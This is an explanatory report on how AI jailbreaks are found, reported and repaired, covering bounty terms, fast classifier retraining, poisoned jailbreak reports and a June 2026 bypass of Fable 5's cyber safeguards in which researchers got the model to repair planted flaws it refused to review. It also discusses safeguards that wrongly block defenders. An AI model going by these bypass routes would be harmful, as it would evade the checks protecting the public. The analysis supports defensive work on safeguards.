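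Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. It would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies about the problem. Each company would publish a rubric clear enough for an outside expert to apply, and ideally, participants could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled that expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like a shared clearinghouse to handle reports for the whole industry.

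The proposal seems reasonable, although both its authors have found universal jailbreaks and would gain credit under looser rules. Anthropic described two classes of attack in January 2026, so it evidently considers some general descriptions safe to publish. The current agreement lets the company alone decide which ones are. Anthropic also runs a 2026 programme for cyber jailbreaks without an NDA.

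The proposal works better for some attacks than for others. AISI's automated attack was hard to rebuild even with help, so a general description revealed little. Some handwritten jailbreaks depend on a trick that fits in one sentence, and a general description may be all an attacker needs. For these jailbreaks, the waiting period protects the public more than keeping the prompts secret does, but a fixed period could end before the company has a good fix.

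Strict terms may also weaken the test by keeping skilled people away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a Hacker News user with a close interest in the subject who thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". If many skilled people agree, surviving for hours in a private bounty is weaker evidence that a safeguard is robust.

After the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Gray Swan divided the information differently. It gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the complete data to two government bodies, AISI and CAISI. It also published the test software and 95 attacks on an open-weight model, all of which had failed on every closed model. A company still did not automatically receive the attacks that had worked on its competitors' models.

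### Crowds and small expert teams

Crowds are good at trying many different attacks. Participants in Anthropic's bounties tried role-play, ciphers, pictures of text and slow escalation over a long conversation, and also found they could fool the grader. Crowds can also compare models on a larger scale than any small team could. Gray Swan now has about 8.5 million red-teaming conversations from its contests and other work.

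Many successful attacks can exploit the same few weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies from their data, which left a cluster of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a bigger collection may contain the same attack many times.

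A few skilled people also produce much of what a crowd finds. In Gray Swan's contest, four individuals supplied all the attacks in four of the five clusters that worked most widely. A contest is therefore partly a way to find experts a company would not have thought to hire. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform, for example, was a lawyer from Melbourne.

Small expert teams seem better at attacks that need special tools, long preparation or several linked steps, such as CAISI's chained attack on ChatGPT Agent. The most direct comparison comes from Anthropic's two-stage system, where bounty participants sent 569,000 requests without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper does not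 describe those experts' access or hours, so skill may not have been their only advantage.

The division is not strict. The crowd in Anthropic's first bounty also found the fault in the surrounding software, the kind of flaw AISI later found at OpenAI by testing whole products. But the work is becoming more technical as companies replace chatbots with agents. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, although about 15,000 still belong to Gray Swan's online community. The new platform offers training for beginners and invites the best performers to private tests, where they sometimes attack models without safeguards and have to sign NDAs.

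## Repairing a safeguard from a few examples

A company that pays for a jailbreak receives prompts that worked on particular questions. To protect the public, it has to block other prompts of the same kind, including ones not yet written. Since 2024, several groups have measured how many examples of an attack a developer needs to do this. For many jailbreaks, one or a few are enough, at least until attackers respond to the repair.

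### The 2024 experiment

Jailbreak defences have a poor record, and outsiders have publicly broken some within hours of release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly block the whole class of attack each one belongs to, rather than rely on a perfect defence.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on three models, GPT-4o and two small open-weight ones, each behind a filter that checked requests before they reached the model. They attacked these systems with six known types of jailbreak and gave the defender only a few successful examples of each. A language model then wrote variations on every example, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. They call this step proliferation, and they made 1,000 attempts at it for each type of jailbreak.

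Of the five repair methods, training the filter further on these variations, mixed with an equal number of harmless requests, worked best. After the defender had seen one example of each type, new attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each type that the defender had never seen, and these succeeded 93.6% less often. A jailbreak that used to work half the time would then work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and about 3% of the time in an altered one.

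Another method had a language model write text-matching rules. It also did well on the original types but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones, probably because such rules depend on wording.

A filter trained on the examples alone let through 12% of attacks, counting original and altered versions together, while one trained on the full set of variations produced by proliferation let through about 1.3%.

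Peng and colleagues tested all five methods on harmless requests from real conversations with ChatGPT, and each method made the systems refuse more of them. The increase was minimal for the retrained filter, but the researchers had adjusted it to keep its refusal rate steady and had trained it on harmless requests from the same collection of conversations. It might refuse more harmless requests from other sources.

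The experiment also did not test how attackers would respond to a repair, because Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance and nobody attacked the repaired filter. They warned that attackers who knew how a developer made its repairs might find ways to exploit the process. They also assumed that the developer would learn of successful jailbreaks afterwards, and noted that repairing a safeguard after a jailbreak succeeds is a poor defence where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

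### Tests on real attacks

Anthropic tried the method on attacks that people had devised against its own classifiers. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date, trained a classifier on variations of the older half, and tested it on the newer half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

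Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to make the new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, though putting a classifier into service could take days. The repair also raised the share of questions wrongly blocked in a set of advanced but harmless biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could reduce these errors by adding more harmless biology to the training data.

This is more realistic than the 2024 experiment because the newer attacks came from people rather than a researcher's list. But those people were attacking the old classifier, and some of them had probably written prompts in the older half too. The result shows that one batch of attacks can predict the next, but not that a repair survives people who are trying to get around it. Other researchers can run similar tests on public data, since *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) collects 3,900 jailbreaks with dates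 from 2023. By its own account, it was also the first work to apply continuous learning to jailbreak detection.

The best evidence from a working product comes from the Chinese company Sangfor, which sells a filter that other businesses put around their language models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that has repaired this filter since April 2026. When a new kind of attack gets through, Sangfor's staff write a description of it and supply at least 30 examples. AI models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, and the system retrains the filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Staff doing the same job by hand needed 40 to 90 hours.

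In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other was an attack in languages with little training text, and the system failed on it twice and handed it to the staff. The models that wrote the training examples were weak in those languages, so the examples were poor. Even with plenty of genuine examples, a developer can therefore fail if it can't produce good variations on them.

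Sangfor's repairs reduced wrongful blocking in the cases that Ming and colleagues studied most closely. The original filter blocked 67% of harmless requests that used role-play, because it treated role-play itself as a sign of harm. The repaired version blocked 1.7% and still caught about 98% of the harmful ones. Roughly half of the new training examples were harmless, which trained the filter not to block requests for role-play alone. Wrongful blocking increased in Anthropic's case, perhaps because harmful and harmless questions about advanced biology are harder to tell apart.

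Ming and colleagues kept the 30 or more starting examples out of their tests. They also tried the filter on published attacks that it had not trained on, and it did nearly as well. But many of the threats, such as help with gambling and several kinds of misinformation, were less serious than biological weapons.

A fast repair method doesn't help if the attack goes undetected. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that looks for unusual requests and learns from them. It typically needs only two training steps to adapt to a new wave of attacks. When Ming and colleagues tested it, its detector never reacted to two new categories of misinformation because the requests looked ordinary, so the filter learned nothing about them.

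These results bear on a dispute over whether companies should accept jailbreak reports. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experiments support them for many attacks. Google's objection has some merit for others, since Anthropic expects to fix many weaknesses in one to 10 days but allows weeks or months for those that require a new defence. Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack of this slower kind, which led to a new classifier design.

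### Attackers who respond to the repair

Attackers can rerun an automated attack after a repair. AISI's attack searches for text that the current classifier fails to block, so training the classifier on text from one search may do little to stop the next. The attack still beat Anthropic's latest classifier three months after publication, making it the clearest published case in which repairing from a few examples was not enough.

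Attackers can also target the repair process. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that doctored jailbreak reports can corrupt the retrained filter, making it block harmless requests on a chosen subject or miss harmful ones. They think a developer cannot have fast repairs, filters that generalise well and resistance to tampering all at once. Screening incoming reports caught about 90% of the doctored ones in their tests, but attackers would presumably try to get past the screening too. A developer can trust examples from a red-teamer it knows more than examples collected from its own traffic.

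Developers may therefore have to accept that a working jailbreak will sometimes exist. Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer. This depends on how often new ones appear and how quickly the company repairs them. If one appeared every 30 days and each repair took five days, the public would have a working jailbreak about a sixth of the time. The periods without one would frustrate an attacker who needs weeks of continuous help, as Anthropic assumes a would-be weapon-maker does, but not someone who needs only one answer.

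### What each level of detail allows

A developer that learns only that a jailbreak exists can monitor more closely and search its records for answers that should have been blocked. For this search, it can use classifiers that are more accurate but too slow to run during a conversation. Anthropic already uses such classifiers to look for jailbreaks after the fact. Willison considers OpenAI's ability to monitor its whole user base for new attack patterns an advantage, though it comes too late for the first victims. If the developer finds its own examples of the jailbreak, it no longer needs the red-teamer's.

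A developer can use a description of the class to write new training data. Anthropic already trains its classifiers on artificial examples, so it can add examples of a newly described trick without having seen a real one. But it is hard to know whether the artificial examples resemble the actual attack. In the 2024 experiment, some of the variations failed to reproduce the trick even though the model writing them had a working example to copy. Sangfor's system also uses a description, but always together with examples, so its success doesn't show that a description alone would be enough.

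With a few working examples, the developer can reproduce the failure, train a filter and check that it blocks those examples. Most of the results above used this level of detail, and it seems to be the best general answer to how much a red-teamer should send. Anthropic also trained a new classifier after Amazon reported a bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026.

The full method lets the developer generate new attacks to test the repaired system. This matters most when the attack is a search that produces different text each time, like AISI's, or when the attacker adapts to each answer. It also matters when the weakness is in how the safeguards work together, because successful attacks may then look very different from one another. Anthropic and OpenAI could use the details that AISI withheld from the public to test their countermeasures against new runs of its attack.

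Some developers can find a method themselves. OpenAI used automated red-teaming to discover a new class of prompt injection against the agent in its Atlas browser, then trained a new version of the model against it and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. But OpenAI said in the same announcement that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a filter that trains continuously on attacks from a generator, which also keeps improving. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine tests. A company with tools like these may need only a hint about where to look, but a small company may need everything the red-teamer has.

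The need for speed also affects how much a red-teamer should send. According to *GuardrailAgent* (2026), new jailbreak variants emerge almost daily while most defences stay the same. A developer that has to reconstruct an attack from a vague report loses days it could have spent on the repair.

### Why software flaws usually need exact steps

A programmer who receives a vague report of a software flaw often cannot tell whether the flaw is real, because it may appear only in one version of the program, with particular settings and a particular input. The programmer also needs a reliable way to trigger the flaw to check the patch. Without one, the programmer can't tell whether a test stopped triggering the flaw because the patch worked or because the test broke. A classifier's developer can work from less precise reports, because they can train the classifier on thousands of approximate examples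 and measure how many attacks get through.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into an automated repair system for ordinary software. One AI agent has to produce a working exploit before another may write a patch. The first agent then attacks the patched program, looking for a different way to exploit the same flaw.

The researchers ran the system on 101 known flaws. In 41% of the runs, the attacking agent found another exploit after the patch blocked the original one. They did not automatically check that each new exploit differed in substance, so the true figure may be lower.

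Human programmers make the same mistake. In 2016, the maintainers of plexus-utils, a widely used Java library, fixed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside its own folder. The fix stopped the reported attack but left a closely related one possible for more than nine years.

Exact steps are therefore necessary for checking a software patch but don't guarantee that the patch is complete. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested the finished patches against exploits the agents had never seen. When an agent worked only from a written description of the flaw, its patches blocked an average of 78.1% of these exploits. Giving it a working exploit added 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Attacking the patched program and repairing it again added another 3.8 points, which was unlikely to be due to chance.

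### Keeping some prompts back

The same problem arises when a red-teamer gives a developer every prompt that worked. The developer can train a classifier to recognise those prompts and then truthfully report that the classifier blocks all of them. The red-teamer has no unshared prompts left to check whether it also blocks others.

Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, says in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of 27 August 2026 that it will try to give developers specific, reproducible examples of the flaws it finds. But it may withhold some information, "such as a subset of particular attack strings", so that it can verify the repair.

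Suppose a red-teamer has 40 prompts that get past a classifier. They choose 10 at random to withhold and send the developer the other 30. The developer retrains the classifier, which now blocks all 30. The red-teamer then tries the 10 withheld prompts, and the classifier blocks only four. If the repair worked equally well on both groups, the chance of all six failures falling among the withheld prompts would be about 1 in 18,000. The classifier has probably learned to block the specific prompts the developer received, rather than the general type of attack.

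Ten prompts are too few to show how much of the class the classifier blocks. It blocked four of the 10, or 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%, so the repair might be nearly worthless or fairly good. Even if the classifier had blocked all 10, the true rate could be as low as 69%. If the red-teamer had withheld 30 prompts and the classifier had blocked them all, the lower limit would be about 88%. Since a single example of each type was enough for Peng and colleagues, a red-teamer could reasonably send 10 prompts and withhold 30.

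The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. If the withheld prompts are slight rewordings of the ones the developer received, the classifier may block them all even if it has learned little. A stricter test would withhold a whole variant of the attack, as Peng and colleagues did with their altered versions. A withheld set also becomes less informative with repeated use, because a developer that keeps retraining the classifier until its score improves is fitting it to those prompts, even if the developer never reads them.

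Developers have a serious objection to withholding prompts, because it leaves known holes open. In the example, six prompts still work after the repair, and the developer could have blocked them the same day. A criminal might discover one independently or steal the red-teamer's notes. If someone then used a withheld prompt to cause harm, the red-teamer would find it hard to justify having kept it back to get a better measurement.

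The risk is smaller if the red-teamer withholds the prompts only until the retest and then sends them with the results. Transluce's policy sets no date for this, and its general 60-day limit covers only how long it waits before telling the public about security flaws. Blocking the six prompts would also do little good if the classifier still missed most of the class, because an attacker could find others. The developer learns from the failed retest that the classifier needs more work, which it might not have learned from a perfect score on 30 familiar prompts.

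The developer of a hosted model may already have the withheld prompts in its records, because the red-teamer had to run them on its servers to learn that they worked. The test would be valid only if the developer agreed not to look for them. The developer could still search for them in an emergency, which partly answers its objection.

A red-teamer can avoid the problem by handing over all 40 prompts and then attacking the repaired classifier again, as AISI did in its rounds of testing with OpenAI. This shows whether the repair holds against an attacker who adapts to it, which no fixed set of prompts can show. It also takes more skilled work, and its results are harder to compare between rounds. The extra work is probably worthwhile for a jailbreak that gives help with biological weapons, but for a less dangerous one, keeping a few prompts back for a week takes less work and adds little risk.

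## The Fable 5 bypass report of June 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and reported it privately to Anthropic. Within days, the US government forced the model offline. Nobody disputes that the technique got Fable 5 to do something it had just refused to do. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this mattered and had no agreed way to settle the question.

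### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong cybersecurity safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find flaws in their own software. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026), Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

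Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and offers Anthropic's models to cloud customers. Amazon researchers found a narrower weakness within about two days of the release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

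*The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects reports that conflict with parts of this account. The *Financial Times* wrote that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday and raised only broad concerns about advanced models. A White House official told *Wired* that Jassy called Bessent on Friday about Fable 5. An anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had asked Amazon to run the test, but *Wired*'s source said Amazon tests such models regularly. If Herrera and Nolan have the dates right, Anthropic had the finding for at most two days before the government heard of it, far less than the 45 or 90 days customary in software.

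An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without further details.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called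 Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The order also excluded foreign red-teamers. thezvi notes that these included AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and cites a report that the British prime minister asked for an exemption but did not get one.

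### Two accounts of 12 June

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, gave the government's side in a post on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

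In its statement that evening, Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Amodei argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Both sides agree that the government wanted the model taken down on Friday and that Anthropic initially left it up. Officials may also have explained by phone what they left out of the letter.

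Anthropic probably already knew how the technique worked. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, writes in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic had privately sent her the research paper and asked for her opinion. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) cites an unnamed source who suggested that her involvement had annoyed the White House and may have helped trigger the controls. If so, Anthropic had the paper before the letter arrived, though it may still not have known why officials considered the technique so dangerous.

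Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had a real chance to repair the safeguard. Sacks says the company could choose between fixing the model and withdrawing it, whereas Anthropic's source says it was ordered to withdraw the model within 90 minutes. A proper repair in that time was unrealistic, given how long Anthropic had earlier needed to train, evaluate and deploy a new classifier, but the company could have paused access while it worked on a repair. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that such a pause would have prevented the controls.

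The bypass may not have been the only reason for the export controls. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. *The Washington Post*, as Herrera and Nolan summarise it, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's release. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, then added about 50 more after the government approved it. Sacks denied that the company's earlier disputes with the administration played any part. If the *Post* is right, fixing the bypass immediately might not have prevented the controls.

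### What the bypass unlocked

Moussouris wrote in mid-June that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. She said the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

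Defenders do this kind of work every day. But as Kahn explains, a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in someone else's software. Anthropic later said that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company had not mentioned in its 12 June statement.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in the report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos and had reached only into the safety margin, where Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless.

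About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read the paper, so the letter reflects what experts thought of such models in general and is little help in judging Amazon's technique. Moussouris had read it, but at Anthropic's request. She also has credentials independent of the company, having co-written the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and served on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

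Sacks objected that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon would almost certainly be serious. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats, because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's paper, because those flaws were easy to find and the same technique might have got Fable 5 to find harder ones that weaker models would miss.

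thezvi sides with Anthropic on the technical question but proposes a test that could show the government was right. Testers would take real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but weaker models could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, they would try to exploit the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did better, the bypass gave attackers something new. Anthropic's published comparison cannot answer this question because it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

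Anthropic's own rules also make the case less clear than the company suggests. In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Under these rules, repairing simple or already identified flaws counts as harmless, finding flaws that other models can find counts as low-risk, and developing exploits counts as high-risk work that Fable 5 should refuse. By that standard, the single exploit demonstration was a failure of the safeguards, even though any of the other models could have written the same code.

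### A repair for one technique

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its fixes inadequate, so Anthropic made further changes.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the withdrawal notice, in which Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. According to DW, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them.

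Anthropic's main fix was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When the technique does get through, the company says, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Moussouris had publicly described the gist of the technique while Fable 5 was offline. Nobody could use her description to attack the model then, but it made a fix before the relaunch more important.

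The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The extra false alarms partly support her prediction, though Anthropic has not said how many there are. In July, she wrote that defenders were still being slowed down.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws, so a user may still get much of what Amazon's researchers got. The repair is therefore useful mainly if the technique could also have made Fable 5 find flaws that Opus 4.8 cannot. The government worried that it could, but Anthropic had said there was no evidence of this.

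The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the classifier leaves the model's abilities intact and argues that it offers no protection against techniques nobody has found yet. That argument may be too pessimistic, since classifiers trained on a few examples have also blocked altered versions of an attack. But Anthropic gave no results for altered versions of Amazon's technique, and did not say how many prompts it tested or whether anyone had tried to get around the new classifier.

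A persistent attacker could still get through eventually. The danger depends on what the successful attempts produce, which the 99% figure does not measure.

The figure also doesn't show how often the classifier blocks honest users. Suppose a million coding requests include 100 that use the technique, and the classifier blocks 99 of them. If it also wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the others, it stops about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 50 for each harmful one. The true rate of wrongful blocks could be much lower or higher.

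Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no numbers from those tests. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement does not say this. CAISI's praise for the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI rejected Anthropic's first changes. Perhaps CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this weakness fixed.

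Officials reportedly first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which was probably impossible. Resilient Cyber describes a mathematical proof, published the same month by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. The government eventually settled for a fix for the reported weakness and promises about future ones.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

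Anthropic thought the dispute showed that the industry needed a common way to judge jailbreaks. Governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and developers had none for deciding which reports to handle first. Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

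Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
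| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns a known technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may not lower this level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair was likely soon. If the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, while one that produces a harmless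 textbook example of a database attack gets CJS-0.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's severity rating depends on timing. Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by many Java programs, became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, it would have given attackers a powerful new capability, and the jailbreak would have rated as severe. The same output today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and attackers would gain nothing.

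Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's technique would probably also score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. That might not have persuaded the government in June, because the score depends on which tasks the assessor tries. An assessor who used only the easy flaws in the report would find no gain, but running thezvi's test might reveal a large one. With the scale, both sides would at least have been addressing the same question.

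Measuring gain against existing tools also lowers the severity rating of a developer's jailbreaks whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The lower rating fairly reflects what an attacker gains, but it credits the developer for something it did not do. If several companies' models share a weakness, each company can cite the others' models as evidence that a jailbreak of its own model adds little.

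Resilient Cyber calls the four criteria a solid foundation but objects to letting companies control a scale that will be used to judge their own models. It compares this to software vendors scoring their own flaws, and would prefer an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author has an interest in that project's success as a founding member, but people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and NIST are founding members too.

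The draft also ignores where a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and has a similar problem. A CVSS severity score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. According to Resilient Cyber, research found that organisations choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random, and the US government has stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines for its agencies.

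Anthropic calls its scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. A more independent body could make the ratings more credible, but it would need the full jailbreak and access to the model to check a developer's claim that an attacker gains nothing.

### New routes for reports

Before Fable 5's return, outsiders had few formal ways to report a cyber jailbreak to Anthropic. In June, the company's public bug bounty on HackerOne covered flaws in its infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks. Anthropic told people to report those by email. Its separate jailbreak bounty covered biology. When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne programme for potential cyber jailbreaks of the model.

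Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals were already using to cripple banks or power grids, it would start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity.

These changes would probably not have prevented the June dispute, since Amazon had no trouble reaching Anthropic. The harder problem was getting the government a reliable technical assessment before it acted. The Treasury secretary learned of the finding in a phone call, and neither person on the call was a security specialist. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary government testing process for advanced models, but according to thezvi it was not due to start until 31 July.

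Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work with the testers, to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. Officials will receive its reports on malicious users before publication, and Anthropic will take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

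The promise to report "significant" jailbreaks lets Anthropic judge which ones qualify. The company considered Amazon's finding minor, so it could have kept the promise in June without telling the government anything. An agreed severity scale would help, for instance if Anthropic had to report everything rated CJS-2 or higher. But Amazon's technique would still have fallen below that threshold if an assessment found no capability gain. If Anthropic also shared short descriptions of lower-rated findings, officials could ask for more detail when they disagreed with a rating.

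Others have said they got past Fable 5's safeguards. Resilient Cyber mentions a claim by the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, but calls the jailbreak "alleged". Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, but conceded that no safeguard is likely to be perfect.

Anthropic has since changed how it gives security professionals access to its models. In July, it said Fable 5 would block high-risk security work until it had better ways to limit that work to trusted users. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* introduced three levels of access for approved users, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The program had previously offered one level, for Opus and Sonnet models only. A classifier must infer from a request whether the user is defending or attacking a system, and verification gives Anthropic some independent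 evidence. This could help its safeguards block fewer defenders, although an attacker who obtained a verified account would face fewer barriers.

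## Reporting a flaw without an agreement with the developer

Amazon could report the Fable 5 bypass directly to Anthropic, but most people who find jailbreaks have no such connection. For example, an independent researcher with an ordinary paid account might find a universal jailbreak that makes a chatbot give detailed help with chemical weapons. The researcher has signed no agreement with the developer and wants it to fix the problem. They have probably already broken the developer's rules, and they may struggle to find anyone who will take the report.

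### Bans, lawsuits and copyright

Developers' usage policies generally forbid attempts to get harmful answers. Breaking these policies also breaks the terms of service, so the developer can close the account or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or any chance to appeal. A ban also ends the researcher's other work with that model.

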